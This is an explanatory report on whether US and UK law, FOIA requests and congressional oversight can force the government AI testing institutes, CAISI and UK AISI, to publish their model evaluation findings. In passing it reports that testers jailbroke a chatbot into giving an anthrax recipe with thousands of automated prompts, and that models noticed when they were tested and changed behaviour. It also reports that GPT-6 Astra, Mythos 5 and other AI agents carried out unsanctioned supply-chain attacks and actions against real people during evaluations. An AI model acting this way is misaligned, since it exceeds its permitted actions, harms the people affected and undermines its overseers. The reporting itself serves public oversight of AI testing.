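# Laws, legislatures and information requests: can they force governments to publish what they find when testing AI models?

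## What the two institutes test and what they must disclose today

The governments of the United States and the United Kingdom each run an office that tests frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The staff examine a model, often before the developer releases it, to try to find out whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon, and how easily a determined user can get past its safeguards. Companies give the offices access voluntarily, under written testing agreements, and much of what the testers learn stays between the company and the government.

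A government can be required to test AI models but not to tell anyone the results. It can also owe its legislature a report that the public never sees. Legislators who write bills on AI testing choose among these duties, sometimes without emphasizing the choice, so the duties to test, to tell the legislature and to tell the public should be considered separately.

### Two offices without a statute

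The US office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement-science agency. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order on AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI on 3 June 2025 through a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows a presidential order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Legislators and journalists have mostly called the centre CAISI.

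Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding.

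CAISI is much smaller than the UK institute. The news agency AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. The AI policy newsletter Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and reports that the UK institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Both budget ratios imply British spending of $80 million to $90 million a year. The staff ratio would put CAISI's staff at about thirty.

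Neither institute has a statute of its own. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, director of the American institute, CAISI, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials told AP, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. No act of Congress prevented any of this, because Congress has never defined CAISI's purpose. Transformer adds that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. CAISI seems to have done its testing only days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. A House bill would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

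The British institute has been more stable and, by most accounts, has more influence across government, but it has no regulatory power either and cannot order a company to hand over a model.

### What the testing looks like

In spring 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four UK AISI researchers try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused at first, but after the researchers used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it listed materials and equipment and gave a step-by-step recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the model. Other UK teams measure hacking ability, for example with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Researchers also study whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

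CAISI does similar work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page, lists six tasks. They include leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assessing foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour. Other tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and working with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Publishing the centre's findings is not one of the six.

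### The testing agreements

The first US agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls each a memorandum of understanding. Under them, the institute would get access to major new models before and after public release, and the parties would jointly research how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute would also give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its UK partner. The announcement does not mention reporting results to the public.

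On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These too cover testing before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs", renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. Outsiders learned of the new terms afterwards, from that one sentence. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department took down the section of its website describing the three new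 agreements and gave no reason.

A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do without creating obligations that a court would enforce, but this depends on its wording, not its title. Outsiders know the wording of the US agreements only through announcements and press reports. The safest reading is that a company that stopped cooperating would lose goodwill and political favour but would not owe damages.

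CAISI also uses cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), a form of contract that federal law provides for joint work between government laboratories and outside partners. NIST lists one with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a partnership of the same type with the data company Scale AI, dating from February 2025. The legal form matters because the statute behind CRADAs has its own confidentiality rules, which can affect what people can obtain through freedom-of-information requests. The 2024 agreements are memoranda. The legal form of the three from May 2026 is uncertain, because Axios refers to them only as agreements.

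UK AISI works the same way. It calls its work with OpenAI and Anthropic "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. The two institutes have also had an agreement since April 2024 to test models jointly and share research and access.

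### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It gave them the same deadline to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That access comes with confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. The order gives the director of NIST a consulting role and does not mention CAISI.

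Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can decline to take part. According to MeriTalk, the arrangement was still voluntary in mid-November, and mandatory review existed only in a bill that two House members had introduced on 10 November.

The order's only provision on disclosure is that the agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not provide for sharing them with the public or Congress. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in a letter to two White House officials, read the order as letting the NSA director decide when sharing is appropriate, but the text is less clear. The director's "determination" seems to concern which models count as covered, and the order does not assign any particular official to decide what to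 share. In any case, a researcher who was refused an assessment could not use the order to compel its release, because under section 5(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

### Three things to ask for, and four audiences

Someone asking about a government test may want the information the company supplied, the institute's findings, or the agreement between the two. The arguments for secrecy differ a good deal among these.

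Supplied information is what the developer gives the institute, including access to the model, documents, training details and safeguard designs. In AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute credits OpenAI and Anthropic with providing "non-public tooling and safeguard details". A company has its strongest claim to confidentiality over this information because these are its trade secrets. Developers may supply less than outsiders imagine, though. The New York Times reports that UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained.

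A finding is what the institute itself concludes, such as a score, a weakness or a judgement of risk. Public employees produce it with public money, so a developer cannot as easily claim it as property. But findings can contain information the developer supplied. A report that a filter fails against a particular attack reveals something about the filter, and attackers can use the report until the developer fixes the problem. The anthrax test is a fair example of a compromise, because the public learned that the safeguards failed but not the recipe or the model's name.

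The testing agreement, which both sides signed, has little to do with the safety of any model. Of the three documents, though, it may reveal the most about disclosure, because it would show whether the institute needs the developer's permission to publish.

The institutes share the most with developers, then with other government agencies. Xander Davies, who leads a UK AISI team that attacks safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. The British institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, and the American order makes the new cyber tests classified from the start. Neither the order nor the announcements of the agreements include a standing arrangement for informing legislators, so they request information by letter. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick in August,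 asking among other things why CAISI could no longer publish its assessments.

The public sometimes learns what an institute found from the company instead of the institute. In September 2025 NIST announced that CAISI had found security problems in OpenAI and Anthropic systems, and it referred readers to the two companies' blogs for the details. The documents both companies publish alongside new models also list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Some of these disclosures are quite specific, but the companies choose what to include.

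### What the institutes publish by choice

UK AISI publishes a great deal, and no statute required it to publish any of the following findings. On 28 September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The result was unflattering to OpenAI, whose goodwill the institute depends on. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine cyber evaluations. A follow-up on 23 October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

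CAISI's recent reports on individual models have been about Chinese ones. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's systems on 30 September 2025 and 1 May 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the executive order took effect. In November, AP wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

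That is too sweeping, because after the reported instruction CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on draft guidance, came out on 24 November. Khanna complains more narrowly that the latest evaluations of Chinese models leave out censorship and propaganda. Recent CAISI reports devoted to an American model are hard to find. The US and UK institutes jointly published pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Since then, US models have appeared mainly as a comparison for Chinese ones. Yet by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that no company ever released, according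 to a NIST figure in Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The British record looks better, but it is weak evidence of how freely UK AISI would publish bad news about a company at home. Nearly all the models named in the institute's headlines come from American or Chinese companies. Britain's closest equivalent to a domestic frontier developer is Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American parent. The institute has tested Google's Gemini and, The New York Times reports, found major safety gaps in it, as in every leading model it has tested. No headline on the institute's list names a Gemini model, though this may be because general reports can cover several models at once.

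No law in force in either country, as of December 2026, appears to require CAISI or UK AISI to publish a finding. The executive order allows some sharing with developers and researchers but gives nobody a right to it. Freedom-of-information laws in both countries let people request records, subject to exemptions, but neither country's law specifically requires an institute to release test findings. The closest thing to an instruction to publish is a line in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Khanna, that directs CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of frontier models for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points. This instruction is policy rather than law, leaves the timing and content to officials, and applies only to models from China.

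## A US freedom-of-information request for a testing agreement

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) is an ordinary person's main legal tool for finding out what CAISI knows. It lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. It covers only records that already exist, so NIST would not have to write a report or answer a question.

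Suppose someone sends NIST two requests, one for the text of CAISI's testing agreement with OpenAI and one for CAISI's evaluation report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The same office would handle both on the same timetable, but NIST's grounds for refusing them would differ a good deal.

### Filing the requests

A requester has to describe the records well enough for staff to find them. A request for the agreement should name the parties and the date, and ask for amendments, annexes and side letters. At least two versions probably exist, because CAISI has renegotiated the 2024 original. A request for the evaluation should cover the final report, the score tables, the message used to send them to OpenAI and any summary for other agencies.

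The requester cannot be sure that an evaluation report exists. NIST might refuse to confirm or deny that it does, a response courts accept when the existence of a record is itself exempt information. That response is easier to defend for an unreleased model than for one whose developer has said publicly that CAISI tested it.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to a Commerce Department bureau in August. The request is a good template. It asks for six narrow categories of records, in any format. It also asks officials to release whatever they can separate from exempt material, and to itemize and justify whatever they withhold. Lawyers call this itemized list a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case.

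In November 2023 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, asked the Commerce Department for emails of anyone supervising certain AI rules. Commerce declined to search for these people without names or job titles, according to the foundation's *Complaint* (2024). The group's lawyers argued that the law doesn't require requesters to provide them, and they may well be right, but a requester who names the office and the job title avoids the argument and the delay.

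### Deadlines, objections and lawsuits

NIST then has 20 working days to decide, or 30 in "unusual circumstances". An acknowledgement does not count as a decision. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2013), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that to make a decision an agency must gather the records, determine what it will release and give its reasons.

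Agencies often miss the deadline. On the same day as its Commerce request, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked NIST for all records on the formation of the US AI Safety Institute, including its charter, funding sources and legal authority. NIST acknowledged the request two days later but had issued no decision by the 13 December deadline, and the group sued on 10 January 2024. The first testing agreements came seven months later, so the request could not have covered them.

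Staff search for records that NIST both possesses and controls. If CAISI's testers worked on OpenAI's computers and left the logs there, FOIA would probably not cover them.

Executive Order 12600, signed in 1987, would also require NIST to notify OpenAI and consider its objections before releasing what may be the company's confidential business information. If NIST decided to release the records anyway, OpenAI could sue to stop it. NIST would have reason to be careful, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose such information without legal authority.

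Officials next black out the exempt passages and release the rest. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, they must mark how much they removed at the place of each deletion, if this is technically feasible and would not reveal anything exempt. If the request is refused, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the department, which has 20 working days to rule. A requester who gets no answer in time can go straight to court, where the agency must justify each deletion and the judge may read the records in private.

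### A lawsuit over the pre-release framework

No known lawsuit has sought a CAISI testing agreement or evaluation report, though requests that never reach court are hard to find outside an agency's own logs. The closest case concerns the voluntary framework, written by officials under the June 2026 executive order, for early access to models.

On 7 August 2026 the group sent its request to four agencies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office. It asked for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the programme, and it requested expedited processing. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Commerce bureau and the Treasury did not respond to the request for expedited processing within the ten days the law allows. The group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's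 *Complaint* (2026) excludes classified information from the request and seeks the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture".

The two sides agreed on a narrower request in September, but on 30 October the government refused all of it. The Information reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the government's letter and index.

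| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs about "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government withheld all 60 pages in full. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November. NIST is not a defendant, and the suit does not seek anything CAISI signed or wrote. But the government used four exemptions that NIST could also try, and the way it used them suggests how it would answer a request about CAISI.

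### Exemption 4 and the Argus Leader ruling

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person" that is "privileged or confidential". For 45 years most courts followed a test from a 1974 case, *National Parks v. Morton*. To withhold information that companies were required to submit, an agency usually had to show that releasing it would cause the companies substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

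The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each grocery store received in food-stamp payments. The Court ruled for the stores, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Breyer, writing for three justices, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

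This makes it easy to withhold most of what OpenAI supplies to CAISI. The company keeps its safeguard designs private, and the testing agreement very likely promises to protect them. A confidentiality clause cannot override FOIA, but after *Argus Leader* it is good evidence that the company's information is confidential.

The agreement itself is harder to fit into the exemption, which covers only commercial terms. In another case that Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington brought, against the Justice Department over contracts for execution drugs, the D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that information is not commercial merely because its release could have commercial consequences. A clause that sets a price or licenses intellectual property is plainly commercial, but one about who approves publication of a government test result looks more like a rule for running a public programme.

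OpenAI would answer that it negotiated the clause as a business and keeps such terms private. The D.C. Circuit has let contractors keep unit prices in signed federal contracts secret, so the government's signature does not mean a term must be disclosed. But unlike those prices, a publication clause does not reveal a company's costs.

### Whether a test result is "obtained from a person"

Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from a "person", which under FOIA can be a company, a state government or a foreign government, but not a federal agency. It therefore does not cover information that the government produces itself, and courts have had to decide how this rule applies when an agency produces information by studying a private company.

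An early case involved government tests much like those of AI models. The Veterans Administration tested private manufacturers' hearing aids to decide which to buy, and Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, asked for the results. In 1969 a federal judge in New York held that Exemption 4 did not cover the results because the agency had generated them. He still let the agency withhold some of the scoring material, relying on a general discretion that later courts mostly refused to use.

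In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1999), a Washington judge treated a federal audit the same way. The auditors had worked from outside records, but their report was the government's analysis, not a summary of those records. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve* (2010), a case about the central bank's emergency loans, the appeals court in New York held that details such as the borrower's name and the loan amount were not obtained from the borrower, because no loan existed until a Reserve Bank decided to make it. A requester could make the same argument about a testing agreement.

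Companies have a good counterargument. In *Gulf & Western Industries v. United States* (1979), the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold parts of its own audit report because readers could have worked out the contractor's confidential figures from them. The court applied similar reasoning in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), a case about the recertification of Boeing's 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. It let the agency black out some of its own comments because they would have revealed what Boeing had submitted. Officials' public promises of transparency did not change the result.

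Under these cases, an evaluation report would probably be divided line by line into CAISI's own findings, such as the share of hacking tasks GPT-6 Astra completed, and OpenAI's information, such as how its filter works. The disputed material would be passages that fall between the two, such as an account of which prompts defeat the filter and why. The more precisely CAISI explains a weakness, the more a reader can infer about the design, and the stronger OpenAI's claim becomes.

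The government is already relying on the inference argument in the framework case. Officials wrote the 28 messages to AI labs, but they claim Exemption 4 because, according to Bot Mutiny, they derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. If a court accepts this argument, OpenAI will have a useful precedent.

### Internal deliberation and foreseeable harm

Exemption 5 covers memos sent within or between agencies that a court would not order the government to hand over in ordinary litigation. Its most commonly used part protects advice and drafts written before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly.

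The exemption for internal memos does not cover a signed agreement with OpenAI. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not cover letters from Native American tribes to the government, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. OpenAI was also pursuing its own interests when it negotiated with CAISI. NIST could use the exemption to withhold its drafts and its lawyers' advice, but not the final text.

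Whether the exemption covers the evaluation report depends largely on whether the report is final and what officials used it for. In *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court protected draft opinions that did not yet represent the agency's settled view. NIST could call an unpublished report a draft, or advice to another agency that was deciding, for example, whether to restrict a model's export. The exemption generally does not protect facts that officials can separate from the advice, and a table of test scores is mostly fact. Still, an agency can argue that its choice of which tests to report reveals its thinking.

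The framework records involve another Exemption 5 privilege, which protects communications with the president and close advisers and can cover final documents as well as drafts. NIST would find it harder to withhold an ordinary report under this privilege, unless the report had gone to the White House to inform a presidential decision.

Since 2016 an agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm "an interest protected by an exemption" (Holzerland and Mulvey 2023, *Foreseeable Harm*). The Department of Justice had earlier applied this test as policy. Boilerplate explanations do not meet it. One court ruled against the Federal Emergency Management Agency because the agency "fails to explain" how release would discourage candid discussion (quoted in FOIA Wiki, *Foreseeable Harm Standard*). In 2021 the D.C. Circuit likewise asked the FBI for a focused and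 concrete explanation.

Judges disagree about what the test adds to Exemption 4. A California district judge held in 2019 that the loss of confidentiality is itself the harm, which means the test adds almost nothing. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the appeals court in New York required foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. That reading restores part of the inquiry that *Argus Leader* removed, and OpenAI would have to explain how disclosing the publication clause would harm those interests.

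### Classified records

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Judges can review a classification, but they give a lot of weight to agencies' statements about national security, and requesters seldom win.

The June 2026 order classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) relied on this to argue that the framework was unclassified. Eight weeks later the government withheld the framework under Exemption 1, writing that release could cause "grave damage to national security".

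This may be proper. The 2009 order that governs classification, Executive Order 13526, allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, as long as a senior official directs the decision document by document. But the government also claims Exemption 1 for messages it sent to AI labs, and a judge might want to know whether all the recipients had security clearances.

CAISI described its own reports as unclassified work. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a tracker's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a shift from CAISI's public process to a classified one run by national-security agencies. It names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials behind the instruction to stop publishing. His office later refused the framework request. A cyber evaluation from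 after June 2026 may therefore be classified from the start, while an older report, or one on chemistry or biology, may not be.

The government has limited grounds for withholding an unclassified report that would help attackers. Agencies used to withhold such material under Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps and data on stored explosives, the Supreme Court confined that exemption to personnel matters. No remaining exemption covers information just because it is dangerous, so officials have a reason to classify it or look for a statute that keeps it secret.

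### Exemption 3 and the 2009 citation rule

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects from disclosure. That statute must leave officials no choice about withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or identify particular types of material to withhold. Congress can add such statutes at any time, and pending AI bills would do so. The foreseeable-harm test does not apply to records withheld under this exemption.

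A statute enacted after 28 October 2009, the date given in a note to the U.S. Code, can exempt records from release under Exemption 3 only if it cites that paragraph by number. A general promise of confidentiality in a newer law is not enough. CAISI has no statute of its own, so NIST has no CAISI secrecy law to cite.

In the framework case the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which does cite the paragraph. That act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that others share with the government. A vulnerability that OpenAI reported to a federal agency could qualify, but a seven-page framework that officials wrote probably could not, unless it repeats such information. The act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless renewed, although every record in the index predates that.

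### The five-year protection for joint research

The exemption statute that best fits CAISI's work is the law on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. It predates the 2009 rule, so it did not have to cite the FOIA paragraph. Paragraph (c)(7) of the law contains two rules.

One rule forbids the government to disclose confidential commercial information obtained from its partner. This adds little to Exemption 4. The other rule covers information that the joint research produces. If that information would have been confidential had the partner supplied it, the laboratory's director may protect it from release, including under FOIA, for up to five years after its development. Summaries such as PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a* merge the two rules and so miss the second, which is more important.

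The five-year rule can protect findings that the hearing-aid case left unprotected. Exemption 4 does not cover CAISI's findings because CAISI made them. Under the research statute, officials ask whether the findings would be confidential if OpenAI had made them and handed them over. An unfixed weakness in a safeguard surely would be, but a benchmark score is less clear because companies often publish their own. Five years of protection would outlast the commercial life of any current model.

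Whether the rule applies depends on the legal form of each agreement. It can apply to CAISI's CRADAs with OpenMined and Scale AI, neither of which builds frontier models. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, however, are memoranda of understanding. NIST seems to choose these labels deliberately, since it lists a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, alongside the OpenMined CRADA.

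NIST could still argue that the label does not matter. The statute defines a CRADA by what the parties do, and an arrangement in which a company provides a model and a federal laboratory provides research staff comes close to that definition. But agencies must keep a record of every CRADA, so a requester should also ask for NIST's list. The argument would look unconvincing if the OpenAI agreement were missing from it. The legal form of the three May 2026 agreements is still uncertain, so even a heavily redacted copy would be useful if it showed the title and legal authority.

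### The likely result for the agreement

A persistent requester would more likely than not get a redacted copy of the 2024 memorandum, probably after suing. The memorandum is final and signed by an outside company, which rules out most of Exemption 5, and the government announced it publicly. NIST could reasonably black out technical annexes, security arrangements and terms on intellectual property. It would have the weakest grounds for withholding the clause that matters most here, on who may publish test results.

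The 2026 agreements would be harder to obtain. Officials have since treated all of a comparable document, the framework, as secret, and they might classify the newer terms or argue that the terms reveal something about classified testing. A ruling for Protect Democracy would make that difficult.

### The likely result for the evaluation report

A request for a recent report on GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability would probably fail under Exemption 1. A final, unclassified report on an American model from 2024 or 2025 has a fair chance of partial release, because the scores and overall conclusions are CAISI's own work and the hearing-aid and audit cases favour disclosure. NIST would withhold the methods of attack and anything that exposed a safeguard's design. If the testing was done under a CRADA, the director could withhold the scores as well.

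Even a successful request yields one document about one model, and the next model needs a new request. FOIA requires an agency to post a record online once the agency has released it and three people have asked for it. This duty applies only after a release, so it cannot force an agency to disclose a finding for the first time.

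## Congressional scrutiny of the US centre

Agencies can use exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to refuse ordinary requests, but the Act is "not authority to withhold information from Congress" (5 U.S.C. 552(d)). If the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, asked for CAISI's report on GPT-6 Astra, NIST could not refuse by citing Exemption 4 for OpenAI's secrets or Exemption 5 for its own deliberations. It would need another ground, such as executive privilege. In *Exxon v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), the D.C. Circuit declined to stop the FTC from giving companies' trade secrets to Congress and presumed that committees would handle them responsibly.

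But section 552(d) does not require an agency to hand anything over, and the Justice Department reads "Congress" narrowly, to mean each chamber and its committees, which normally act through their chairs. A 2017 opinion from the department concluded that individual members, including a committee's ranking member (its senior member from the minority party), have no oversight authority of their own unless their chamber or committee delegates it. Agencies can therefore treat most letters from members as requests they are free to decline, and nearly all the known letters about CAISI are of this kind.

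Giving a document to Congress does not make it public. The D.C. Circuit held in *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979) that the Army could still withhold a memo from a FOIA requester after showing it to a congressman.

### What Congress can use

Hearings are the most visible tool, but witnesses can choose to say little. At a House Science hearing in July 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's ranking member, displayed a leaked chart that seemed to show White House involvement in National Science Foundation grants. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, denied any such involvement and gave no further details, according to FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*. Lofgren relied on a leak because the minority could not order the agency to produce its records.

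A House committee can issue a subpoena by majority vote or let its chair issue one alone, so the minority cannot issue one itself. An old statute, 5 U.S.C. 2954, partly makes up for this. It requires an agency to supply information requested by any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, on matters within their committee's jurisdiction. It is unclear whether courts would enforce it. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2020 that House Democrats could sue under the statute over the lease of a Trump hotel, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped the case.

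The minority can also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which in practice gives ranking members' requests the same priority as chairs'. In August 2026 Representative Bennie Thompson and other Democrats asked it to examine staff cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lost nearly a third of its workforce (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). A similar audit of CAISI could cover how the centre decides what to publish and whether developers can block publication. The GAO has a statutory right to agency records and publishes most of its reports, but it must keep confidential material as secret as the agency does. A report on CAISI would therefore be more likely to describe the publication clause in general terms than to give a named model's score.

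Congress also controls CAISI's money and can attach binding conditions to it in a spending law. More often, the appropriations committees put instructions in the report that accompanies the bill, such as requiring an agency to brief them within 90 days. These instructions are not law, but agencies usually follow them because the same committees write the next year's budget.

This threat has lost some of its force. Lofgren told FedScoop that agencies were withholding money that Congress had told them to spend, and she wants future laws to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent" (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026)). Cutting CAISI's $10 million would also punish the wrong people. The instruction to stop publishing reportedly came from Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials outside the centre, so a condition on his office's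 budget would be better targeted.

The public may get to read an agency's report to Congress if a statute, rather than a committee report, requires it. A law passed in 2022 makes agencies send such reports to the Government Publishing Office, which posts them online. Agencies can still withhold whatever FOIA exempts, so a report on CAISI's evaluations, like the annual one the House bill on the centre would require, could be published without its findings on American models.

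### When the executive refuses

If an official defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case for prosecution. The prosecutor works for the Justice Department, which has maintained since 1984 that it will not prosecute an official who withholds documents because the president has claimed privilege.

The House can also sue to enforce a subpoena, but courts are slow. Its Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 but did not interview him until June 2021, after a new administration had agreed to a settlement. House subpoenas lapse at the end of each two-year Congress. If a committee subpoenaed an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in early 2027, the lawsuit to enforce it could easily still be in court when that Congress ended in January 2029, and by then few people would be using the model.

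Executive privilege is strongest for advice to the president, so the administration would have trouble using it to withhold a table of scores that NIST staff compiled. It could more easily justify withholding messages about the scores. If CAISI's staff send their conclusions to the White House office that recently asked for informal reports, the administration can describe more of them as presidential advice.

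Classification determines which members of Congress hear a finding and where, though it does not entitle the executive to keep the finding from all of them. Officials brief members on classified findings in a closed room, often without most of the members' staff. The choice of testing agency also matters because it affects which committee oversees the work. The Science Committee holds most of its hearings in public, while the intelligence committees, which oversee the National Security Agency (NSA), mostly meet in private. The June 2026 executive order gave the classified cyber benchmarking to the NSA and other agencies, which moved that work away from the committee most likely to discuss it openly.

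### How a member could publish a finding

A committee that obtains a finding can vote to publish it. Members acting alone have some protection under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which says they "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for "any Speech or Debate in either House". The Supreme Court also applies the clause to other legislative work, including committee proceedings. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel convened a subcommittee and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that prosecutors could not question him about the reading, but that the clause did not cover his arrangement with a private publisher. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) it ruled that the clause did not protect a senator's newsletters and press releases either.

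Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, a member of Congress with a copy of CAISI's report on GPT-6 Astra could read it into the record of a hearing without risking prosecution or a lawsuit from OpenAI. Posting the same report on social media would be riskier. The member's own chamber could still censure or expel them or take away a committee seat. A member who read out a working method for defeating a safeguard would probably also be left out of future briefings.

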